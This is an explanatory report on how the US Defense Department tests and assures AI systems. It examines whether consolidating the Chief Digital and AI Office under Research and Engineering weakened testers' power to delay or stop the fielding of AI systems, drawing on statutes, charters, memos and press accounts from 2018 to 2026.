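# Does Consolidating Military AI Offices Subordinate Testing and Assurance to Deployment?

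## Who tests military AI in the United States, and who can stop it being fielded?

The US Department of Defense develops and buys AI systems, and it also tests them. Since 2022, one office, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), has had a part in both jobs. Does that leave the testers too weak to stop a system from being fielded before it is ready?

The department created the CDAO by merging its central AI, data, digital service and analytics units. In August 2025 it put the office under its chief technology officer, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Whether the merger weakened testing depends on what testing involves and who had power over it before the merger. Much of that power was outside the merged units, with programme managers, the armed services and a test director whose post Congress created in 1983.

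A simple example is an image classifier that scans drone video and flags the frames that seem to contain a vehicle, so that an analyst doesn't have to watch hours of empty road.

### What the tests check

The department calls this work test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testers measure what a system does and judge the results. They verify that it meets its specification and validate that it serves its intended use. A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, a classifier may find trucks in daylight footage, as its specification requires, but be of little use to a unit that flies mostly at dusk.

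Developmental testing comes first. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes it in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) as testing done by contractors and the government to get feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. For the classifier, engineers would run the model on footage people have already labelled and count its mistakes.

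A contractor who quotes only accuracy can make a poor classifier look excellent when few frames show a vehicle. Suppose the footage has 10,000 frames, 100 of which show a vehicle, and the model flags 90 frames, 72 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 80%. Its recall, the share of the vehicle frames that it found, is 72%. Its accuracy, the share of all frames that it sorted correctly, is 99.5%, because it rightly ignored nearly all the empty ones. A model that never flagged anything would still have an accuracy of 99%.

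Operational testing follows, and the government runs it. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users, together with the evaluation of the results. Testers would now give the classifier to ordinary analysts working with a live feed, haze and camouflaged trucks. They would watch the analysts as well as the model, because analysts may start to ignore the flags after three false alarms, or trust them so much that they stop looking at the rest of the footage. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires testers to examine how well users can predict the system's actions and react to unexpected ones.

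The same manual covers live-fire testing, which for a tank means shooting at it to see what happens. For an AI system, it includes testing against data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, where an attacker might disguise a truck so that the model misses it.

AI assurance means using all this material to make a case. Jane Pinelis, then chief of the CDAO's AI Assurance Directorate, told a symposium that its goal was to provide the arguments and evidence that a system can meet its requirements and perform adequately in its operational environment (GovernmentCIO Media, *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support*, 2022). For the classifier, the claim might be that analysts find more vehicles with it than without it. A trial with analysts would support the claim, and anyone reading the case could check whether the trial included snow. Jin and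 Kapusta (2025), who work at the department and at the non-profit research organisation MITRE, proposed an assurance framework built around explicit claims of this kind as a way of "swiftly fielding" effective AI without overlooking critical risks. An assurance case can therefore speed up or slow down a system's fielding, depending largely on whether the person who finds a flaw in the case has the power to act on it.

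The classifier also needs an authority to operate before it can run on a department network. This formal approval depends mainly on security risk, such as who can log in and what an intruder could reach through the software, so a classifier that misses half the vehicles could still qualify. Congress has pressed for faster decisions, and the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology* summary lists a measure to expedite them. The defence act of December 2025 requires the military's chief information officers to set up an expedited review for software and hardware products, according to *FY26 NDAA Highlights Cybersecurity*, from the military communications association AFCEA.

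### Why AI is harder to test

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and a tester can read them, but no line of code in the classifier defines a truck. The model learned to identify trucks from patterns in labelled pictures, and if most of the trucks in those pictures stood on sand, it may in effect have learned to detect sand. Test results therefore depend heavily on which pictures the testers use.

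The Department of Defense's manual deals with this by separating the data. Developers fit the model to training data and adjust its settings with validation data. Developers and testers share the ordinary test data, so that both measure the finished model in the same way. Testers also hold an independent test set, which shares no examples with the other data and which developers never see. It must contain unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. Without such a set, a contractor could innocently keep adjusting the classifier until it did well on the same pictures used to grade it.

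Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same pictures can produce different models. Engineers may then compress the chosen model to fit the drone's computer, and compression can change the model's behaviour again. A test result applies only to the version tested, under the conditions of the test.

Both the model and the conditions it operates in can change after fielding. A classifier that did well over desert in summer may meet snow, or trucks that the enemy has begun covering with nets. Engineers call it data drift when inputs move away from those the developers prepared for, and the manual requires test organisations to make timely detection of it possible. The developer will probably respond to drift by retraining the model, which leaves analysts with a classifier that nobody has tested in its present form. The manual has the programme manager draft the criteria that will trigger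 new operational testing after fielding. This is sensible in one way, because the programme manager knows the update schedule, but the programme manager is also the official responsible for delivering the system.

Testers inside the department have been open about these difficulties. The developmental test office's page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as still emerging. In a briefing for that office, *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) urged the department to treat testing as a process that starts with the system's life cycle instead of a single event. The 2024 manual concentrates on supervised learning, the technique behind the classifier, because the procedures for testing it are the most mature. The manual leaves out reinforcement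 learning and generative AI until their testing procedures mature, so it has no procedure for an office that wants to field a chatbot.

### Who does what

The programme office is the government team that manages the system's development and contracts. It can have its own developmental testers, who run tests or review the contractor's data. It must also give the operational testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and provide the computing infrastructure for their tests.

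Each military department has its own test organisations. The Army Test and Evaluation Command does both developmental and operational testing. The Air Force splits the work between the Air Force Test Center, which does developmental testing, and a separate operational test centre. The Navy has an Operational Test and Evaluation Force. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the Air Force set up its Test Center in 1951 to bring scattered test functions under one organisation, partly for consistency. That earlier merger involved only testers, whereas the CDAO combined testers with people who build and deliver systems.

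Above the services, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing through a dedicated office. For programmes under oversight in acquisition category ID, a class of very large programmes, the Under Secretary approves the developmental test strategy. For other programmes under oversight, the Under Secretary independently analyses the test data and advises the official who makes the decision. GAO notes that the Under Secretary is also responsible for technology development and prototyping. The Under Secretary was therefore already responsible for both development and the oversight of developmental testing before the CDAO was placed under Research and Engineering in 2025.

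The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational and live-fire testing, which the services carry out. According to DOT&E, the office selects programmes for an oversight list, approves their operational test plans, sends observers, analyses the data independently and reports on the results. By law, the Director may only advise on developmental testing. Programmes outside the list get much less of the office's attention, and the number under operational test oversight fell from 251 to 152 during the 2025 staff cuts, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

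The CDAO mostly advises and writes rules. Under the 2024 manual, it sets policy on how to define testable requirements for AI, issues guidance and best practices, and works with the other two offices on common tools. The manual gives it no role in approving a particular programme's operational test plan.

None of these testers makes the final decision. For a conventional acquisition programme, the milestone decision authority decides whether the programme can move from one phase to the next. Depending on the programme, this official may be the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who also enforces the manual's testing rules for the systems they oversee in that role. A separate official grants the authority to operate.

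### Three powers that are easy to confuse

Writing test methods, reporting results and stopping a system from being fielded are separate powers, so an office can have a large role in testing and still be unable to block a bad system.

Several offices write testing methods. The research and engineering office published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), DOT&E issued the manual on operational testing, and the CDAO produces guidance. GAO's review of the department's test rules covered policies but not guidance, because policies require action while guidance is generally not binding. An office that writes an excellent guide to testing image classifiers may therefore have no way to make a programme manager follow it.

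DOT&E has the strongest power to report. After the operational testing of a major programme, the U.S. Code requires the Director to give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items are effective and suitable for combat. Congress's defence committees must receive the report exactly as the Secretary of Defense received it, though the Secretary may attach comments. A damning report can embarrass a programme and give Congress a reason to cut its budget, but the programme can still go ahead.

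The Director can directly delay a major programme at only two points, and has no veto. Operational testing can't begin until the Director has approved the test plan and its funding in writing. The department also can't make the final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batch, until the Director has reported and the committees have received the report. The report doesn't have to be favourable. The law also allows for the department putting a system into operational use before the report exists, in which case the Director only has to report as soon as practicable.

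These provisions suit tanks and aircraft better than software. The Army can field the classifier in an afternoon by copying a file to every ground station, so there is no production line to hold at a low rate. A modest software project may also not qualify as a "major defense acquisition program", which covers programmes that meet a definition elsewhere in the law and any others the Director designates.

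For new software, the law has since gone further. Section 218 of the defence act of December 2025, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, sets up an alternative test pathway that exempts programmes from the initial operational test. The Director may not insist on approving their test activities in advance. The Director can therefore no longer delay these programmes, but keeps unrestricted access to their raw test data and must cover them in the annual report. It is debatable how many programmes this affects. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, described the pathway as available to certain software programmes but not guaranteed to them. The statutory definition looks broader, since it includes any acquisition programme "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after the day the act became law.

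The official who grants the authority to operate, by contrast, can keep the classifier off a network. That official is the person best able to stop it, but is mainly concerned with security and may never learn how many trucks it misses. The people who know may only be able to record the number.

### What would make a tester subordinate

A tester is subordinate to deployment to the extent that the people responsible for getting a system into use control the tester's work and what becomes of it. Four questions make this concrete:

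1. To whom does the tester report?
2. Can the tester delay or stop fielding?
3. Who controls the tester's staff and money?
4. Can the tester report to Congress or the public without the developer's consent?

The answers for a single tester can be mixed, as they are for DOT&E. On the first question, it is well protected. The current statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, makes the Director and staff independent of every official responsible for acquisition and lets the Director take concerns directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval. The President can dismiss the Director but must give Congress the reasons. In December 2025, Congress added a duty to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. It is not yet clear what that duty will mean when a test result threatens a delivery date.

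DOT&E is stronger still on the fourth question. The Director sends Congress an annual report by 31 January and must supply an unclassified version if the main one is restricted. The services may comment on the draft, but they can't block it.

Funding is the weak point, because the cost of the operational tests that the law requires comes out of the budget of the system under test. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers rely on programmes for funding and have none of their own for new digital tools. The Director's office has a separate line in the President's budget, and the Secretary must now request enough money for it to do its job. That requirement also dates from December 2025, after the Secretary had already cut the office's staff.

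A programme's own developmental testers would do badly on nearly all four questions. They work for the programme, depend on its budget, and have no channel to Congress comparable to the Director's. But they may do the most to improve the classifier, because they find its faults while there is still time to fix them.

Separating testers from developers also has drawbacks. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers there had historically held back their findings until they had signed the final report, so engineers learned of faults late. GAO wants the department to involve testers earlier, while a programme is still drawing up its acquisition strategy. It also disputes the common complaint that testing causes delay, arguing that tests more often expose problems that began with unrealistic plans. A tester who shares an office with the developers may therefore do better work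 than one in another building. The four questions, however, concern what happens when that tester finds a serious fault and the developers want to ship anyway.

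## Which offices were merged, and why?

The CDAO brought together four organisations that had answered to three different officials. None of the four had testing as its main job.

### The four predecessors

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the department's central AI organisation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a memo of 27 June 2018 placed it under the Chief Information Officer, who runs the department's networks and cybersecurity. Well before the merger, the centre was responsible for both developing AI and moving it into operational use. It coordinated AI projects costing more than $15 million a year and ran large projects of its own, in areas such as disaster relief and predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

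The Defense Digital Service was a small team of technologists who took on urgent software projects. It reported directly to the Secretary of Defense, and its leaders tended to believe that this let them work quickly, according to Federal News Network, which covers the US government.

The Chief Data Officer was responsible for making common, usable data available across the department. That might mean making sure an Army team training the drone-video classifier could use Air Force footage. By law, this post belonged to the Chief Information Officer's organisation.

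Advana, an analytics platform, came from the Comptroller, the department's chief financial officer. It combined financial data from across the department that auditors needed to check the accounts.

Some accounts add a fifth predecessor, the Maven programme, whose software now helps commanders follow a battle and combine intelligence. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise* includes it, but the CDAO's own history lists only the other four.

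### The merger of 2022

Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered the merger in a memo dated 8 December 2021. That memo is attached to a second one, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), which she signed on 1 February 2022, the day the new office began work. She set a target of 1 June for full operation, and DefenseScoop reports that the office became fully operational in 2022.

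The four organisations joined on different terms. The CDAO replaced the JAIC. The Defense Digital Service began reporting to the Secretary's office through the head of the CDAO. The Chief Data Officer's staff moved to the CDAO, but the law required the officer to keep reporting through the Chief Information Officer. The December memo didn't include Advana, which Hicks added in February.

The new office reported to Hicks, and through her to the Secretary. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a promotion from the JAIC's place under the Chief Information Officer, but the promotion may have come earlier. Hicks's December memo cites the 2018 law on the department's AI work, "as amended", as the basis for the office reporting directly to the deputy secretary, which suggests Congress had already changed the JAIC's position.

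Hicks justified the merger by writing that the department had made progress with data and AI but needed closer coordination to speed up decisions and give troops better tools. A senior official who briefed reporters said that each office had been working "as if the others don't exist". Their work overlapped in some places and left gaps in others. The official also said that companies usually keep data and AI outside the chief information officer's department. The offices were a little less isolated than the official suggested, since the CDAO's history lists several joint projects from 2021. In one, the JAIC and the Chief Data Officer helped the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, to use AI and data.

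John Sherman, the Chief Information Officer, also ran the new office at first. He wanted the merger to create "end-to-end" cohesion, from collecting and cleaning data to advanced analysis, according to The Watch's *U.S. Defense Department moves closer to digital cohesion*.

None of these officials gave better testing as a reason. It came up only in the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), where Hicks divided the work among senior officials. She gave the CDAO the lead on policy for AI assurance and for Responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to making AI trustworthy. The CDAO was to work with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and DOT&E on this policy. Assurance was therefore one of the new office's duties from its first day.

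The same memo gave the Under Secretary the lead on AI policy from basic research up to developmental prototypes, and the CDAO the lead on adoption from operational prototypes to everyday use. For the classifier, the Under Secretary's policies would apply while engineers worked out whether a model could spot trucks from the air. The CDAO would take over once a unit was ready to try it. Both were principal staff assistants, a rank for senior officials who advise the Secretary, so neither could give the other orders.

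The CDAO also inherited powers from its predecessors. The JAIC had authority to buy systems, and the officials who exercised it now worked under the CDAO's direction. The CDAO also gained the Defense Digital Service's right to request waivers of department rules, with a deadline for the rule's owner to reply. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* describes an office with authority over policy, research and procurement, which the department normally splits among three under secretaries. This mix probably mattered more for testing than the number of offices merged, because the same person could now lead assurance policy for AI systems, support their development and buy them.

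Hicks signed the CDAO's formal charter on 18 November 2024, although she had wanted it ready for her approval by June 2022. The charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), cancelled the founding documents of the JAIC and the Defense Digital Service, made the head of the CDAO the department's Chief Data Officer, and added duties on testing methods. It had the CDAO report directly to the Secretary, but accounts of the next reorganisation still describe the office as reporting to the deputy secretary.

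### The move of August 2025

The arrangement lasted nine months after the charter. On 14 August 2025 Hicks's successor, Stephen Feinberg, gave the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering "authority, direction, and control" of the CDAO, with immediate effect. DefenseScoop obtained his memo, which listed four aims:

- bring AI strategy, development and implementation under one official, to deliver systems faster
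- connect research, engineering and operational use more closely
- settle who would look after and pay for the big AI platforms
- streamline management and oversight while keeping the duties set by law

Feinberg presented the move as a way to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan, which had called for the department to adopt more AI. He gave the Under Secretary, Emil Michael, 60 days to write an AI strategy and 120 days to propose changes to the CDAO's charter and plans for Advana and the Maven Smart System. He wrote that "all actions must accelerate, not impede, our ability to field AI capabilities."

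Michael gave his own reasons that December, at a round table covered in GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Consolidates DIU, CDAO Under R&E to Streamline Innovation*. He said the Pentagon had too much duplication, and that he could sort out overlaps more easily if the organisations worked for him. He thought the department's attempts to build its own AI had been a "dead end", and said the CDAO would now distribute commercial models to as many of the Pentagon's three million users as possible.

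Testing was again missing from the stated reasons. That is weak evidence about anyone's intentions, because reorganisation memos are short and Feinberg kept the CDAO's legal duties in place. But he told officials to accelerate, and DefenseScoop's detailed account of the memo includes no guidance on what to do if a test result gave them a reason to wait.

### Was it a demotion?

Several former officials objected within days that the move would slow AI down. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had been the JAIC's first director, told Breaking Defense that taking an office away from the deputy secretary sends the armed forces a message that AI "isn't a priority". He thought the change would have made more sense if the department had been further along in adopting AI.

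Plumb and Horowitz (2025) made the longest case against the move in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Both had been senior officials in the department, and Radha Iyengar Plumb had run the CDAO, so she was defending her old office. They argued that putting AI in the research office would signal to the military that AI was still a science experiment. They also argued that the CDAO's projects would have to go through the ordinary administrative and budget process, which had slowed AI before.

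Their main example was Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the department's effort to link sensors and commanders across all the services. The CDAO led the work, with military users, engineers and senior leaders developing the software together. They wrote that the programme reached a first usable version in 18 months and was in use around the world six months later. They feared that an office lower in the hierarchy couldn't repeat this.

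The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which helps the military buy commercial technology, had also once reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Senior officials reportedly felt this had reduced its influence, and Congress later required its director to report directly to the Secretary. The Congressional Research Service called the CDAO's August move "an effective demotion" and suggested that Congress might consider the same requirement for the CDAO.

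The department said the change would make it easier to move AI "from laboratory to battlefield". An unnamed defence official said it would add no new layers of review. A former official, also unnamed, said the change would be good news if it meant that AI was becoming a normal part of the department's work, but that a research office seemed an odd place to put something the military needed to roll out fast.

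Both sides thus wanted faster adoption but disagreed about which reporting line would produce it. Testing was a minor part of the debate. Shanahan pointed out that Feinberg's memo didn't mention the CDAO's links with the combatant commands, which had helped it try out new systems in the field and deploy them. Plumb and Horowitz thought the department could move faster and still use AI responsibly with its existing safeguards, such as human oversight. The Congressional Research Service came closest to addressing testing when it suggested that Congress could ask GAO to study how different reporting lines affect the department's ability to field AI "safely, efficiently, and at the speed of relevance".

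Events since the move don't fit well with the critics' prediction of a slower office. Michael (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that 1.4 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, in its first five months. One fast rollout doesn't prove that the reorganisation caused the speed, but it makes it hard to argue that AI had become a low priority. If the critics were right, the move might even have eased the pressure on testers, because a slower office would send fewer systems through testing.

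### Who reports to whom now

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, extended the consolidation on 9 January 2026, in the memo *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026). It named six organisations as an "innovation ecosystem" led by Michael:

- the CDAO
- DIU
- the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new military uses for existing systems
- the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research
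- the Office of Strategic Capital, which steers private investment towards technologies the military needs
- the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees test ranges and budgets

Hegseth complained of a "tangle of overlapping organizations" in which several offices fought over the same mission. Unlike Hicks and Feinberg, he included testing in his argument, as a way to increase speed. He wanted "continuous test and evaluation" so that the military could add new technology to its systems quickly, and he criticised a development process that holds technology back at a series of gates. Continuous testing could suit AI well, since a model may change every few weeks. But in a conventional programme, an official must review the test results at each gate before letting the programme proceed.

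The table shows how the reporting lines changed.

| Organisation or function | 2020 | 2022, after the merger | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central AI office | JAIC, under the Chief Information Officer | CDAO, under the Deputy Secretary | CDAO, under Research and Engineering |
| Defense Digital Service | Secretary of Defense | CDAO | Absorbed into the CDAO |
| Chief Data Officer | Chief Information Officer | Chief Information Officer, but working with the CDAO | Head of the CDAO, under the 2024 charter |
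| Advana | Comptroller | CDAO | Split up; its general data platform is with the CDAO |
| Oversight of developmental testing | Research and Engineering | Research and Engineering | Research and Engineering |
| Test Resource Management Center | Research and Engineering | Research and Engineering | Research and Engineering |

In January 2026, the department split Advana, separating its financial management work from a broader War Data Platform, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

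By 2026, the office that promotes AI, the office that oversees developmental testing and the centre that manages test resources all reported to Michael. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) confirms all three reporting lines. The official biography of the developmental test office's executive director, *Christopher C. Collins*, also places that office within Research and Engineering. The U.S. Code's *Department of Defense Test Resource Management Center* requires the centre's director to report directly to the Under Secretary.

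Two of these three lines are old. Congress put the test resource centre under the Under Secretary in 2018, and supervising developmental testing was already part of the Under Secretary's job. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) shows that DARPA, the Office of Strategic Capital and the test resource centre were under the Under Secretary before Michael took the post, although he told the House subcommittee that a "fundamental reorganization" had brought the six organisations under him. The CDAO was the new addition. The consolidation gave the official who already supervised the testers a second job, getting AI into use across the whole department. It did not move any testers out of an independent office.

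Congress also had speed in mind when it re-created that official's post in 2016. The Senate Armed Services Committee complained of "pervasive caution and slowness" in the department and wanted more willingness to experiment and fail. It meant failures that happen early and cheaply and teach engineers something. Such failures depend on testing, so the two duties don't have to conflict.

Suppose the CDAO wants to give the classifier to every drone unit, but the developmental test office thinks the test footage included too little snow. In 2022 the two offices worked for different senior officials, and either could have taken the disagreement to the deputy secretary. In 2026 Michael can settle it himself. He may well side with the testers, but nobody outside his organisation has to hear that they objected. The developmental test office might never have been involved in a small software project,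 in which case the move would have changed little. DOT&E stayed outside Michael's organisation.

The test resource centre has some power over whether systems can be tested properly, though it doesn't judge individual systems itself. Its director reviews the test budgets of the services and defence agencies and certifies whether they are adequate. The services need the director's approval to close test facilities or make other significant changes to them. The law once required the Secretary to tell Congress about budgets the director found inadequate, but an editorial note in the U.S. Code lists that duty among those that ended in December 2021. Under Hegseth's memo, Michael reviews the centre and the other five organisations every year so that each "earns its place" by its effect on warfighting advantage.

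DIU is a partial exception. Michael supervises its administration and resources, but Hegseth's memo preserves the director's legal right to deal directly with the Secretary. Owen West (2026), then the unit's director, described it to the House subcommittee as both a principal staff assistant and an organisation aligned with Michael's strategy. The direct line was still in place that October. *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (Vincent, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said the acting director was reporting to Hegseth. West wanted DIU to be the department's fastest organisation at signing contracts and fielding technology. He also complained that new products get stuck because companies can't get access to testing, so even an office devoted to speed may want more testing.

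On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026), following a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the government. The department said existing programmes would continue without interruption. Nearly all the documents about the office use its old name. The redesigned website lists only two officials, the head of the office, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). Pentagon spokespeople would not describe the office's current structure, so the public can no longer easily find out who, if anyone, leads its work on assurance.

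## What testing powers did the merged office get?

The CDAO's formal powers over testing come from two memos that Hicks signed on 1 February 2022 and the charter that replaced them in November 2024. These documents made it the department's lead office for AI assurance policy and had it develop test methods for others to use. They gave it no express power to delay or stop a system that another component wanted to field. ("Component" is the department's word for its services, commands, agencies and other parts.)

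### The memos of 2022

The Department of Defense memo that opened the CDAO lists its general functions as setting strategy and policy for data and AI, removing barriers to their adoption, building shared digital infrastructure, spreading proven software, and sending technologists to help in a crisis. The list doesn't include testing, though it is hard to see how anyone could identify proven software without it.

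Hicks mentions assurance in one sentence of the Department of Defense's companion memo on roles, where she has the CDAO lead policy "in collaboration with" Research and Engineering and DOT&E. Elsewhere in the memo, she has officials act "in coordination with" one another, but she doesn't explain the difference. Neither phrase specifies who decides when the offices disagree.

Leading on policy is also different from judging a particular system. A policy might require every programme to hold back an independent test set, but it wouldn't entitle the CDAO to inspect the classifier's test set and reject it for containing too little snow.

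### The charter of 2024

The charter, the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 5105.89 Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), lists 41 duties. The first is to be the department's principal officer for accelerating the adoption of data, analytics and AI. Another is to work with other senior officials to find new ways of removing "outdated and counterproductive barriers" to adoption.

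Two of the CDAO's duties deal directly with assurance and testing. It leads "AI assurance strategy, guidance, and policy", which includes applying the department's AI Ethical Principles, and it develops methods, tools and best practices for testing AI. The assurance clause no longer mentions Research and Engineering or DOT&E, so on paper the CDAO now leads this work a little more independently.

A separate part of the charter lists eleven specific authorities, none of which lets the CDAO suspend or reject another component's system. Suppose the Army wants to field a version of the classifier that finds 72% of vehicle frames in clear weather but only 45% in haze. The table shows what the CDAO could do about it.

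| Power in the charter | What the CDAO could do about the Army's classifier |
|---|---|
| Obtain reports and information | Ask the Army for its test results |
| Issue department-wide policy | Require haze tests for all such systems, after other offices have reviewed the draft |
| Vet and sponsor AI for joint use | Decline to spread the classifier beyond the Army |
| Advise the Chief Information Officer on security measures for AI | Argue for stricter conditions on the authority to operate |
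| Run its own acquisitions | Stop the purchase, but only if the CDAO is the buyer |

Of the CDAO's powers, issuing policy comes closest to letting it stop a deployment. The CDAO can use policy to assign duties to other components, although it must go through the service secretaries to reach officials in the services. An instruction that nobody may field a classifier before it passes a bad-weather test, for example, would make testing a condition of deployment. But the offices bound by such an instruction would review it first, and only the head of the CDAO can issue new policy, because the charter forbids delegating that power. A chief of testing who wants a new rule must therefore persuade the head, whose first listed duty is adoption.

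The charter also lets the CDAO, within its assigned responsibilities, exercise all the authority that the Secretary of Defense has from statutes, executive orders and interagency agreements, unless the law reserves that authority to the Secretary. An official could argue that this includes the power to halt the Army's classifier. That argument looks weak because the CDAO's assigned responsibilities are to lead policy and develop methods, and it must follow the department's other rules.

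The CDAO's testers have much less power to report to Congress than DOT&E does. The charter requires the office to communicate with Congress through the department's legislative affairs staff, or to coordinate with the Comptroller when dealing with the appropriations committees. The office has no equivalent of the DOT&E Director's annual report.

Feinberg gave Michael 120 days, until 12 December 2025, to propose changes to the charter. As of August 2026, the Department of War's official index, *DoW Directives*, showed no revision. It still listed the charter's original date and no change number, along with one related 2025 memo that may be Feinberg's. Two months later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* still cited the charter as the source of the CDAO's responsibilities. The move thus seems to have left the written powers over testing unchanged.

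### The power to ask for waivers

*DOD Directive 5105.87 Director, Defense Digital Service (DDS)* (2017), the Department of Defense's charter for that service, set the procedure for the waiver requests that the CDAO inherited from it. The office that owned a rule had four business days to decide on a request. If it refused, it had to document its reasons and promptly send them to the Secretary or deputy secretary, who would make the decision. Granting a waiver required no such review, so it was easier than refusing one.

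The power applied to the department's own rules and policies, which could in principle include rules on testing. If an instruction had required another month of trials before the classifier went onto a network, the CDAO might have asked the instruction's owner to waive it and expected an answer within a week. The founding memos contained no comparable procedure for a tester who thought the trials needed more time.

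The Defense Digital Service had not used the power as intended in its charter. Defense One (2024) reported that its directors granted themselves waivers, and that the service's lawyers told the inspector general the practice was "essentially established by precedent", beginning with the first director. A 2021 inspector general's report found that one director broke department policy by using the encrypted messaging app Signal and encouraging others to use it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Defense Digital Service Support of DoD Programs and Operations* (2024) concluded that the directors had exposed department information to additional cybersecurity risk. It recommended that the CDAO create a clear process for waiver requests from its own directorates and keep records of them.

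Later that year, a new charter cancelled both the 2022 memo and the old directive. Its list of authorities includes no express right to request waivers and no deadline for answering requests, which rule owners previously had to do within four days. The CDAO can still ask for waivers as part of its duty to remove barriers. The official index still listed the old directive in August 2026, probably by oversight.

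Michael's organisation has since gained a stronger power. The Barrier Removal Board, which Hegseth announced in January 2026, can itself waive requirements not set by statute, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

### Who did the testing before and after the merger

The JAIC had its own testers two years before the merger. Jane Pinelis, a statistician who had directed testing for Project Maven, became the JAIC's first chief of test and evaluation in January 2020. That May, the JAIC reported that her team worked with the center's project teams to do "algorithm, system, and operational testing on every AI product".

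The team had recently bought a test harness for the centre's logistics project. This software runs vendors' models on representative data, measures accuracy and other qualities, and helps testers recommend which models to field. For the classifier, the team could have run three companies' models on the same footage and told the project's leaders which one found the most trucks. The leaders, who worked for the same director as the testers, could have ignored the advice.

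Edwards (2021), in *JAIC to Issue Multiple Award Contract to Support DOD’s AI Testing Needs*, reported that the centre also planned a contract with several companies to offer testing services to every department office working on AI.

In January 2022, weeks before the merger, the JAIC put testing and Responsible AI under a single chief of AI assurance. DefenseScoop's *JAIC creates new position for ‘AI assurance’* reported that Pinelis would take the job and report directly to the JAIC's director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen. Groen by then reported to the deputy secretary, so the chief tester was two levels below the department's second most senior official. A spokeswoman said the combination would help put the Responsible AI principles into practice through "a robust assurance process". But Pinelis was to do the job part-time alongside a post at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics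 Laboratory, and the JAIC had yet to hire permanent heads for the two units under her.

At first, the merger changed little in this arrangement. Pinelis became the CDAO's chief of AI assurance. She oversaw the testing and Responsible AI directorates at both organisations, according to CSIS's *Jane Pinelis*. Underline's *Yevgeniya (Jane) Pinelis* says her team tested the CDAO's own products and developed tools and standards for testers across the department. The CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), a leaflet from that first summer, stressed that nobody could test an AI system in every operating condition, so monitoring had to continue.

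Later charts suggest that AI assurance lost its separate place near the top. An undated chart that the CDAO showed at a procurement forum has ten units below the head of the office and the deputy. Acquisition and cyber assurance each have a unit, but none is named for AI assurance. The organisation chart of 13 February 2025 shows a single deputy for "Acquisition & Assurance" (CDAO, 2025). Responsible AI appears separately, apparently under the deputy for policy. If so, the office had undone the combination that Pinelis was hired to lead and had put assurance with the people who buy systems.

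Assurance in that deputy's title also covered security. A CDAO biography from after September 2025, *Danny Holtzman*, describes Holtzman, the acting deputy, as the senior leader for cyber assurance. He was also acting executive director and the CDAO's Authorizing Official, who grants systems authority to operate. He could therefore have kept a CDAO classifier off the network, which Pinelis's job gave her no evident power to do. But that would have meant blocking a purchase by his own acquisition staff.

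### How a programme would use the office's guidance

Much of the CDAO's testing work was meant for people outside the office. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a CDAO briefing, describes three kinds of work by the office's assurance team: writing best practices, building test tools and helping individual programmes with their assessments. The team wrote mainly for working testers with no AI expertise, and wanted to get them to "an ~80-90% solution". The briefing cites a report which found that programmes were paying for test resources locally but consistently wanted central support.

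In May 2024 the CDAO announced four frameworks for planning tests, covering the model, its integration into a larger system, its human users, and its performance in operations (CDAO, 2024). More detailed guidebooks and accompanying codebooks were to follow.

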